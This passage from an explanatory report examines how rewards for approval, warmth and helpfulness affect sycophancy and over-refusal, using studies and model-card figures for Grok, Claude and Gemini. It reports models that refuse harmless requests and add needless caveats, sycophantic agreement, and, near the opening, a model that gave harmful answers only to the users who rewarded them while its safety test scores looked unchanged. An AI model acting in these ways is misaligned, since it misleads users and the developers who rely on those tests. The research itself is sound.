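The researchers instructed the simulated users to approve of harmful answers, so the experiment shows how such approval affects a model, not how often real people give it. Even when only 2 percent of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful answers, while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests were about the same as before training, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that an earlier fix still worked.

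Williams and colleagues then mixed in safety data from HH-RLHF and a similar collection. Even when this data made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, the harmful behavior in therapy chats hardly fell, although scores on the standard tests improved. This was probably because the safety data covered other prompts. In conversations with users who rewarded encouragement, little in training opposed that reward, so the safety data had a low effective weight where it was most needed.

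Having a judge model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not everywhere. In the booking task, the model stopped lying but began discouraging users from booking by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The team used small models from 2024, and the largest, Gemma-2 27B, also became more harmful.

### Whether warmth brings agreement with it

Developers also train models to be friendly, and a reward for friendliness, like one for approval, might favor agreement. In the Oxford experiments reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, then fine-tuned five models on the results. They instructed GPT-4o to show empathy and validate feelings but keep every factual detail the same, according to the preprint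 *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

The warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief, and 12.1 when they also expressed an emotion. On a test of harmful requests, the warm models refused about as often as the originals. The team's main evidence that warmth itself caused the increase in errors is a control in which it fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The changes in those models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

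Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warm ones. The original replies did about as much harm as the warm ones. On a test of truthfulness, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.74 to 0.65 in both cases. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the mismatch between long chats and short factual questions, which amounts to the overwriting explanation.

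Both findings may be right. The cold-style control used larger models and about a tenth as many conversations, so it was less likely to overwrite what the models had already learned. Shi and colleagues' results are weak evidence either way about sycophancy, because their models started out agreeing with the user in at least 93 percent of cases and had little room to get worse.

Neither set of fine-tuning experiments used rewards, but Shi and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy and smaller rewards for length and quality. Empathy improved, resistance to sycophancy fell slightly, and honesty and factual recall got worse. They call these results preliminary because they come from one run with one model.

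Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide a better-controlled test. They had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics rewarded agreement anyway. The social harmony rubric favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each value, the team trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO twice, once on a rubric that emphasized the value and once on a rubric that favored its opposite.

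After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained for the opposites and 37.9 percent under a neutral rubric. For all 20 values, training for the value led to more inappropriate agreement than training for its opposite. The average gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6.0 points.

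This is good evidence that a friendly-sounding reward can favor sycophancy without anyone intending it. But the effect is small, and the team chose values that were likely to show an effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The wording of a rubric seems to matter at least as much as the value it names, so a developer might avoid the problem by rewriting the rubric instead of adding another reward term to offset it.

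The link between agreeableness and sycophancy also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 open-weight models told to play more or less agreeable characters. The more agreeable characters were much more sycophantic in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but some other models showed no relationship or the reverse.

### What developers report

xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025 after training that focused on style, personality and helpfulness, according to heise online's *Grok 4.1 aims to be more emotional, creative, and factually accurate*. Its score on a test of emotional intelligence rose from 1206 to 1586. On a test in which users suggest wrong answers, the sycophancy rate in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the version that reasons before answering and 0.23 for the one that doesn't. The Decoder suggested that the pursuit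 of emotional intelligence had made the model more eager to please. The card doesn't say so, and it reports that xAI trained the model against sycophancy. If that training lowered the rate, as the card states, something else in the update raised it by more.

xAI described an explicit counterweight for the next version. A language model judges how severe an undesirable behavior is, and training lowers the reward accordingly. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the rate on the same test is 0.04 for the standard version and 0.03 for a version that uses several agents. In a separate audit, the rate at which Grok validated users' delusions went from 0.04 in Grok 4 to 0.08 in Grok 4.1 and 0.02 in Grok 4.20.

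The counterweight view predicts this rise and fall, though each release also changed much else. The recovery looks narrower on another test, in which xAI gave its models pairs of conversations that differed only in the user's opinion and counted how often the answers differed substantially. The rate was 0.36 for Grok 4 and 0.35 and 0.38 for the two versions of Grok 4.20. The penalty may have taught the model to stop endorsing wrong answers without making it less responsive to users' opinions.

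Anthropic described a similar adjustment in a late-2025 post on user wellbeing. It had Claude models continue old conversations in which an earlier Claude may have been sycophantic, and measured how often the new models changed course. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more, changed course 37 percent of the time. In testing, its pushback could feel excessive, so Anthropic reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 changed course only 10 percent of the time. Anthropic thinks the results reflect a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

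Yet on Anthropic's automated audit, which plays out new conversations from the start, all three 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. Reducing the pushback evidently didn't bring sycophancy back everywhere. In 2026 Anthropic reported that, after it added training data on relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 in those conversations and improved in other kinds of guidance too. Developers can therefore reduce sycophancy considerably between releases, even if some trade-off with warmth remains.

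Too much pressure against agreement can lead a model to the opposite error, withholding validation that the user deserves. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without an instruction to put accuracy first. The instruction made all eight less sycophantic, but it also increased the opposite error in seven of them. A prompt that expressly allowed warmth still increased this error in two of the four models that received it. Although an instruction isn't a reward, training could have the same effect if it penalized every agreeing answer, whether or not the user was right.

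## Helpfulness against harmlessness: a fixed trade-off or a movable one

Training against harmful answers can go too far, just as training against flattery can. Suppose one user asks an assistant how to get into a neighbor's wifi network, and another asks how to get back into their own after losing the password. The assistant should refuse the first request and answer the second, but the two are worded similarly and much of the same information would answer both. If a developer rewards the model for refusing requests like the first, it will give fewer harmful answers, but it will also refuse more requests like the second unless the model can tell them apart.

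If the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness were unavoidable, every gain in helpfulness would weaken a safety fix. Whether it is unavoidable depends on how well a model could do on both goals at once.

### Moving along the frontier and moving the frontier

Imagine that a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses when the score exceeds a cutoff. Harmless requests have scores that follow a bell curve centered on 0. Dangerous requests have higher scores, also on a bell curve, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The errors depend on the cutoff and on how far apart the curves are:

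| Center of dangerous requests | Cutoff | Violation rate | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2% | 16% |

A model is on the frontier if no other use of the same data and methods would reduce one error without increasing the other. Moving along the frontier improves one goal and worsens the other, as when the cutoff drops from 1.0 to 0.5 and the curves stay put. Moving the frontier itself means changing the data, the methods or the model so that better combinations become reachable. Pushing the curves further apart does this, and both errors can then fall, as they do between the first row and the third.

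A model can also perform worse than the frontier allows. If the model in the first row refused an extra tenth of all requests at random, its violation rate would be 14 percent and its unjustified refusal rate 24 percent. Lowering the cutoff instead could reduce the violation rate to 10 percent with the same rate of unjustified refusals.

On the balance view, making a model more helpful will make it less safe only if the model is near the frontier and the update moves along it. The typical example is an update that changes only the relative weights of the helpfulness and safety rewards. Better data or a differently designed reward can make a model more helpful without making it less safe. If a more helpful model is less safe, that doesn't prove there was a trade-off, because the developer may have left out a dataset, as Anthropic did with an early version of Claude Opus 4.

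### Two sets of human preferences

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured the conflict in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected two sets of comparisons from crowdworkers. For helpfulness, the workers asked a model for assistance and picked the better of two answers. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the more harmful answer. The main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

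The team trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse was also true. A model trained only on helpfulness presumably does badly on harmlessness because it gives the higher score to whichever answer does what the user asked.

Bai and colleagues varied the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10 percent, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on a mixture learned both goals, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. In another experiment, they kept the data fixed and multiplied the training penalty for mistakes about harmlessness by up to 10. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in the smallest model and 1.5 percent in the largest.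 They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, which would correspond to curves that lie further apart.

Many early versions of the assistants they trained with these rewards recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure, a problem that accuracy figures don't show. The team concluded that it had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. Replying "I can't answer that" scores well on nearly any hostile prompt and is easy to learn, as writing shorter answers was in the mathematics experiments. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

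That remedy changed the balance but left a flaw in the comparisons. Crowdworkers picked the worse answer to hostile prompts, so the harmlessness data didn't show what an excellent answer looked like. The team wanted a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains its objection and perhaps talks the user out of the plan, but the data had no examples of this behavior to reward. The conflict also seems particular to these two goals, since adding comparisons of article summaries to the mixture didn't make large reward models worse at judging either the summaries or the original data.

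More recently, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on the public version of the same data, HH-RLHF. They tested them on XSTest, which pairs dangerous prompts with harmless ones that resemble them:

| Training comparisons | Prefers refusal when it should | Prefers an answer when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
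| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

Only the mixed models had learned much about which requests are dangerous. Averaged over harmlessness and helpfulness, they scored 75 percent, while the two kinds of specialist scored 52 and 51. Tanwar and Atanasova emphasize that the specialists beat the mixed models on the measure they were trained for. But a reward model that always preferred refusal would score 100 on harmlessness and 0 on helpfulness, and the harmlessness specialists came close to that.

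They also found evidence that the two goals compete for the network's capacity. About half of the neurons most active in one kind of specialist were also among the most active in the other, compared with 30 percent expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models reduced accuracy on safety tasks by 10 points, whereas switching off the neurons specific to one goal reduced it by about a point or less. When they copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into a mixed model, the two copies tended to shift its safety judgments in opposite directions. Limited capacity should matter less in larger networks, which fits the trend with size that Bai and colleagues found.

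### Constitutional AI

Anthropic traced its assistant's evasiveness to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the crowdworkers' judgments about harm with a model's judgments, guided by 16 short written principles.

The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful. It answers a hostile prompt, criticizes its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi. The model's first answer recommends an app, its critique says that hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy, and its rewrite advises against it. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on such rewrites and on ordinary helpful answers. The resulting model wrote pairs of answers to hostile prompts, and another model chose the less harmful answer in each pair according to a principle.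 The team then trained the reward model for reinforcement learning on these 182,831 choices and 135,296 human choices about helpfulness.

Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants found the new ones less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. The new assistants were also "virtually never evasive". The frontier seems to have moved, but by less than the comparison suggests, because crowdworkers were now told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. The older assistant had learned from comparisons made without that instruction, so it was marked down for evasive answers that its training had probably rewarded.

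The new method still involved a trade-off. Each further rewrite raised the harmlessness score and lowered the helpfulness score. Having the judging model reason step by step made the assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. Overtrained versions scolded users, or assured them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". But Anthropic dealt with evasiveness mainly by changing the comparisons that had rewarded it, so giving harmlessness more weight later would bring back less evasiveness than it would have with the old comparisons.

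### Safe-completions

OpenAI's earlier safety training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this could fail. They describe two prompts that requested the same technical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly more suggestive of harm.

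Their alternative judges the answer rather than the request. One model scores the answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. A refusal can earn some helpfulness if it explains itself and offers a lawful alternative. The reward is the product, h × s. Hypothetical scores for a request like the pyrotechnic one show how this differs from a sum:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Sum with helpfulness tripled | Product |
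|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| General guidance without the figures | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

Tripling the weight on helpfulness makes full instructions the best answer when the helpfulness and safety scores are added. When they are multiplied, it triples every reward and leaves the ranking unchanged. This protection is limited, because an answer that gave away a few of the figures and scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would earn 0.63, slightly more than the safe guidance.

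To test safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. An automatic grader judged four answers per prompt from each version, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers to dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The two versions gave about the same number of unsafe answers to clearly harmless prompts and to clearly malicious ones. The safe-completion version's safe answers were also more helpful, by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts and by less for the other types.

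Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent; the rest were ties. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by similar margins, but those two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

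Changing the safety training made the model more helpful with little or no loss of safety. This is good evidence that the refusal-trained version had not reached the frontier between helpfulness and safety, because from there a simple reweighting of the reward terms could not have produced this gain. The one exception was a small increase in unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit activity, and the paper suggests that those failures were less severe.

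The gain in helpfulness is harder to interpret. On the automatic grader's scale, a flat refusal gets 1 point and a refusal with safety advice gets 2, so part of the gain on malicious prompts may come from refusals that add advice. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behavior to allow general information that models previously had to refuse, so a model could give more help without committing more violations. The reviewers' ratings are less open to this objection because the reviewers used their own judgment of what is safe.

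The training also affected how severe the failures were. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the two models in the controlled pair were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to these prompts, 14.7 percent carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. A plain violation rate would not show this difference, because it counts all unsafe answers equally.

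### Both errors across many models

If every model sat on the same frontier, those with fewer violations would have more unjustified refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found no such relationship among 21 open-weight models (r = −0.03). Their results on OR-Bench, a test built around harmless requests that look unsafe, include these:

| Model | Harmful answers | Unjustified refusals |
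|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.00% | 9.47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Qwen did better than both Llama and Airavata on both measures, so Llama and Airavata could in principle have improved on one without getting worse on the other. Falcon, Qwen and DeepSeek look more like points on a trade-off frontier. DeepSeek is a poor trade-off compared with Qwen, because its refusal rate on harmless requests was only half a percentage point lower and its rate of harmful answers was almost 30 points higher.

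Individual developers may still face a trade-off despite the missing correlation. Models trained with different data and methods have different frontiers, so comparing them can hide a trade-off that exists within each. The figures for harmful answers are also less reliable than those for refusals, because the study's two automatic judges often disagreed about harm.

Results were less encouraging in a harder test, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which examined how Korean models and well-known global ones handled requests bearing on national security and public safety. No model kept both harmful compliance below 15 percent and unjustified refusals below 2 percent. Solar Open, a Korean model, rarely complied with harmful requests but refused about 19 percent of harmless ones, the most of any model. Three other Korean models rarely refused harmless requests but complied with harmful ones more than the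 median model.

Changes in training can still improve the trade-off. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers with a method meant to teach the general role of a helpful but safe assistant. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fully refused 27.2 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts after the new method, compared with 40.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. With Qwen2.5-3B, the new method raised full compliance with harmless prompts from 24.0 to 35.6 percent while safety on standard tests stayed about the same, so a better balance was evidently possible. But both methods left the models refusing much more than they had before any extra safety training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also reports that models complied with more harmless requests when safety measures were introduced earlier in pretraining.

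### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives both errors for several models, on single requests in seven languages. It covers the bare model, which developers reach through an API, and the version on Claude.ai, which has a system prompt with safety instructions. Subtracting Anthropic's harmless response rates from 100 gives the share of harmful answers:

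| Model | Harmful answers, API | Unjustified refusals, API | Harmful answers, Claude.ai | Unjustified refusals, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 0.35% | 1.21% | 0.55% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 1.49% | 0.49% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |

All four models gave fewer harmful answers and refused more harmless requests on Claude.ai than through the API. Each model has the same parameters in both places, so this is probably the clearest case of movement along a trade-off frontier, although the models also reasoned before answering at different rates in the two sets of results. The exchange was favorable, with harmful answers from Opus 5 falling by 2.2 percentage points and its unjustified refusals rising by 0.4.

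Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the bare model's unjustified refusals fell by about three quarters while its harmful answers rose by more than two fifths, an apparent trade-off. Fable 5, a more capable model, did better than Opus 5 on both measures, so not every model has to give those extra harmful answers to refuse so rarely. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that sometimes contained too much practical detail.

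Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier release, had a similar problem. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for the model, unjustified refusals fell from 0.71 percent for Opus 4.6 to 0.06 percent, while harmful answers rose from 0.73 to 2.16 percent. Almost all of the increase came from illegal and controlled substances, a category Anthropic had just added to the test. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25 percent of those requests, and Opus 4.6 on less than 5 percent. If the model had only become more willing to answer, harmful answers should have increased across more categories. A gap in the training data on drugs would explain the increase better, and a developer could fill that gap without making the model refuse more requests on other topics.

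Other Anthropic releases went the opposite way. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on that model's card, notes that Opus 4.5's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests reached 99.78 percent, while its refusals of harmless requests rose to 0.23 percent, from 0.13 percent for Opus 4.1 and 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5. The harmless requests it refused were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. In Anthropic's tests of cyber-related coding requests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

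By contrast, OpenAI reports that in its tests GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 both in handling harmful requests safely and in helping with legitimate ones, and that it added fewer judgmental caveats. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This refusal rate is weaker evidence of a better trade-off, because it isn't paired with a rate of unjustified refusals for legitimate security work.

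Anthropic's releases often seem to trade helpfulness against harmlessness along a fixed frontier, while OpenAI's latest release seems to move the frontier. Neither company published a comparison in which only the weight of a helpfulness or safety reward changed, so the cards can't show whether rewards caused the trade-offs. On Anthropic's tests, the remaining errors are also so rare that a few difficult topics can determine the result.

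### How much of the conflict is inherent

Better training can't remove the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness when well-meaning and malicious users send identical requests. Suppose 99 researchers and one attacker ask exactly the same question about a dangerous pathogen. A model that has only the text of the question can't give the researchers full details and withhold them from the attacker.

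Safe-completions reduce this conflict by giving part of an answer. In the pyrotechnic example, GPT-5 withheld the figures and pointed the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and licensed professionals. For someone planning a legal fireworks display, that is better than a flat refusal but still less than they asked for. The loss of helpfulness now comes from missing detail rather than refusal, so a count of unjustified refusals would mostly not capture it.

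When a request's wording doesn't show whether it is harmful, information about the user can help. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic gives vetted people and organizations access to Mythos 5.1, which has the same parameters as the public Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters deliberately block some harmless uses to widen the safety margin. Adjusting safeguards to the user can serve legitimate experts better at the same level of risk, if the developer identifies those experts correctly.

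However, much of the conflict that researchers have measured does not involve dual use. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish and refused to help set up a website for debate about free speech, though neither refusal protects anyone. Such errors come from training that links refusal to sensitive words. Constitutional AI and safe-completions both show that better comparisons or a better reward can remove many of them.

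The results suggest that crude data and all-or-nothing refusal caused most of the early conflict, and that the remaining conflict is concentrated in dual-use subjects. On Anthropic's broad tests, recent models refuse well under 1 percent of harmless requests through the API and answer 2 to 4 percent of harmful ones badly. No model came close to matching both rates on the security requests in *ROK-FORTRESS*. The tests differ in difficulty as well as subject, so the contrast is only suggestive.

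The balance view is a reasonable default for fixes involving dual-use biology or cybersecurity. An update there that only gives more weight to helpfulness will probably increase violations. On ordinary subjects, models have been able to improve on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a rise in violations after such an update more likely comes from a gap in the data or a badly built reward, which the developer can repair without giving up the gain in helpfulness.

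## Gemini Flash: safety scores and instruction following across releases

Google has released six versions of Gemini Flash, its cheaper line of general-purpose models, since Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each version, it published changes in several safety scores from the previous version, along with a helpfulness score. On the balance view, one kind of score should often worsen when the other improves. The clearest example is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which followed instructions much better than its predecessor but broke Google's content rules more often.

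### Gemini 2.5 Flash against 2.0 Flash

Google offered a preview of the model in April 2025 and made it generally available in June. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares both versions with Gemini 2.0 Flash, in percentage points:

| Test | April preview | June release |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, text prompts | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Violations, prompts with images | +9.6 | +12.9 |
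| Violations, several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Tone of refusals | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Instruction following | +30.1 | +33.5 |

In the first three tests, an automated grader checks whether the model's answers break Google's content rules, so an increase in the score is a regression. The rules cover child sexual exploitation, hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. The tone test measures how objective the model sounds when it refuses.

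The instruction-following test measures whether the model follows instructions "while remaining safe", so Gemini 2.5 Flash can't have gained 33.5 points by obeying harmful requests, unless the grader failed to recognize them as harmful. The gain must come mostly from requests that have a safe answer, including harmless ones that 2.0 Flash refused.

Between April and June, the increase in text violations more than doubled, while instruction following gained only another 3.4 points. That would be a poor trade if Google ran the same tests on both versions, but it may not have. The preview's text and image figures match those published in April, so Google may have copied them from the earlier card and run its revised tests only on the June version.

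The regression became news in late April, and the coverage used the preview figures. The OECD's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its AI incident monitor, describes the model as producing "4.1% more unsafe text" and connects this to Google's plan to open Gemini to children under 13. The wording is misleading because Google's figures are percentage points. If 2.0 Flash had broken the rules on 10 percent of the test prompts, an increase of 4.1 percent would bring the rate to 10.4 percent, while an increase of 4.1 points would bring it to 14.1 percent. Google did not publish the actual rate. Also in April, Fortune reported that an AI governance expert had called the safety information in the model card for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager".

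### Google's explanation

Google says that it trained Gemini 2.5 to follow instructions better and that the new models are more willing to engage with prompts that earlier ones may have wrongly refused. Its staff reviewed the flagged answers by hand and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious", and were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction.

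False positives could easily increase when a model refuses less, because a refusal gives the grader little to flag. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, 200 of which the old model refused and the new one answers acceptably. If the grader wrongly flags one in ten of those answers, the measured violation rate rises by 2 percentage points even though none of them broke the rules.

Google did not say how many of the losses were false positives and how many were real but mild violations, which still break the rules. The old model's score presumably included some false positives too, so a fair correction would remove them from both scores.

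Google also had evaluators outside the development team test the model, in what it calls assurance evaluations. It withholds the prompts from the developers so that nobody can train a model to do well on them. The evaluators found 2.5 Flash similar to 2.0 Flash on content safety, including child safety. This suggests that the overall risk did not rise much, but the evidence is hard to weigh because Google published no figures, and a test that rarely detects mild violations in fiction would miss the reported regression.

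### The same upgrade on other tests

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5*, the technical report on the model family, compares both 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives the change between 2.0 and 2.5, again in percentage points:

| Test | 1.5 to 2.0 Flash | 2.0 to 2.5 Flash | 1.5 to 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, English text | −12.7 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
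| Violations, other languages | −7.8 | +8.9 | +1.1 |
| Violations, prompts with images | +5.2 | +1.2 | +6.4 |
| Tone | +1.5 | +6.4 | +7.9 |
| Helpfulness and instruction following | −13.2 | +26.8 | +13.6 |

The first column shows that Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the rules much less often in text than 1.5 Flash. But Google found that the 2.0 models refused a wide variety of harmless requests. When it trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse less, about a third of the reduction in rule-breaking disappeared in English, and all of it disappeared in other languages.

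For English text, each of the two upgrades seems to trade violations against helpfulness, but in opposite directions. Over both upgrades, Google seems to have made the trade-off between them less severe, since 2.5 Flash did better than 1.5 Flash on both. In other languages and with images, however, 2.5 Flash had more violations than 1.5 Flash.

The technical report and the model card agree on the direction of every change from 2.0 Flash to the June release of 2.5 Flash, but not on the size. The increase in violations across languages is 8.9 points in the report and 1.55 in the card. For prompts with images, the increase is 1.2 points in the report and 12.9 in the card. Google revised its tests over this period, and the report doesn't specify which build of 2.5 Flash it covers, so different tests or different builds could explain the discrepancies.

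The report also includes a harder test, in which other Gemini models try to provoke bad answers and learn from the attempts that succeed. Unlike the other tests, this one comes with actual rates:

| Model | Unhelpful answers | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 9.5% | 38.3% |
| 2.0 Flash | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| 2.5 Flash | 6.6% | 26.9% |
| 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 24.3% |

In this test too, 2.5 Flash was slightly less safe and slightly more helpful than 2.0 Flash. The dangerous content tested includes instructions for causing real-world harm, so the rise in violations seems to conflict with Google's statement that it saw no increase beyond sexual and hateful material. However, the 1.7-point difference may only reflect luck in the attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, was both safer and more helpful than 2.0 Flash.

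### Five later releases

Google stopped reporting instruction following in the Gemini 3 cards and reported unjustified refusals instead. It now had a more direct measure of overcaution, but readers lost the only helpfulness score that would have connected the new models to 2.5 Flash. The table compares each later Flash model with the one before it, in percentage points:

| Model | Text violations | Violations, several languages | Unjustified refusals |
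|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash, December 2025 | −3.1 | +0.1 | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | −3.9 | −2.6 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | −1.35 | −5.45 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | +1.17 | −0.48 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | −0.4 | +5.4 | +1.1 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash is the newest model in the main Flash line, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index. The index also lists Gemini 4 Argon, which is newer but does not have Flash in its name.

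The largest figure for refusals, −10.4, is also the least clear, because the text of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) does not specify whether it is good or bad. The test's name suggests that lower is better, but Google describes the test as measuring the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe", which would make higher better. The cards for 3.6 Flash and later models add "Lower is better", which resolves the ambiguity only for those models.

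Earlier cards support the same conclusion. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) labels a 3.7-point increase in unjustified refusals "non-egregious", a label Google otherwise uses for increases in violations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives its increase of 0.8 the same label. So Gemini 3 Flash very probably refused fewer harmless requests than 2.5 Flash.

If so, Gemini 3 Flash improved on both text violations and refusals. Google built it from Gemini 3 Pro, which was not a modification of any earlier model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes a smaller model, also based on Gemini 3 Pro, whose text violations were 1.18 points lower and unjustified refusals 14.41 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. But the new base model didn't guarantee improvement on both measures. Gemini 3 Pro's own text violations were 10.4 points lower than 2.5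 Pro's, while its unjustified refusals were 3.7 points higher.

Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash moved in the opposite direction from 2.5 Flash, with fewer violations and slightly more refusals. Google DeepMind reports that it strengthened 3.6 Flash's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained the model to minimize refusals for beneficial uses. Unjustified refusals still rose by a quarter of a point. They might have risen more without the training to minimize refusals, but Google published no such comparison.

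Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse than 3.6 Flash on both measures, though Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes their performance as similar. Gemini 3.8 Flash had slightly fewer text violations but more refusals, which looks like another small trade toward safety. On the multilingual test, however, its violations rose by 5.4 points, so it got worse in both respects there. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) says that safety in languages other than English "regressed slightly".

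### Which changes are large enough to matter

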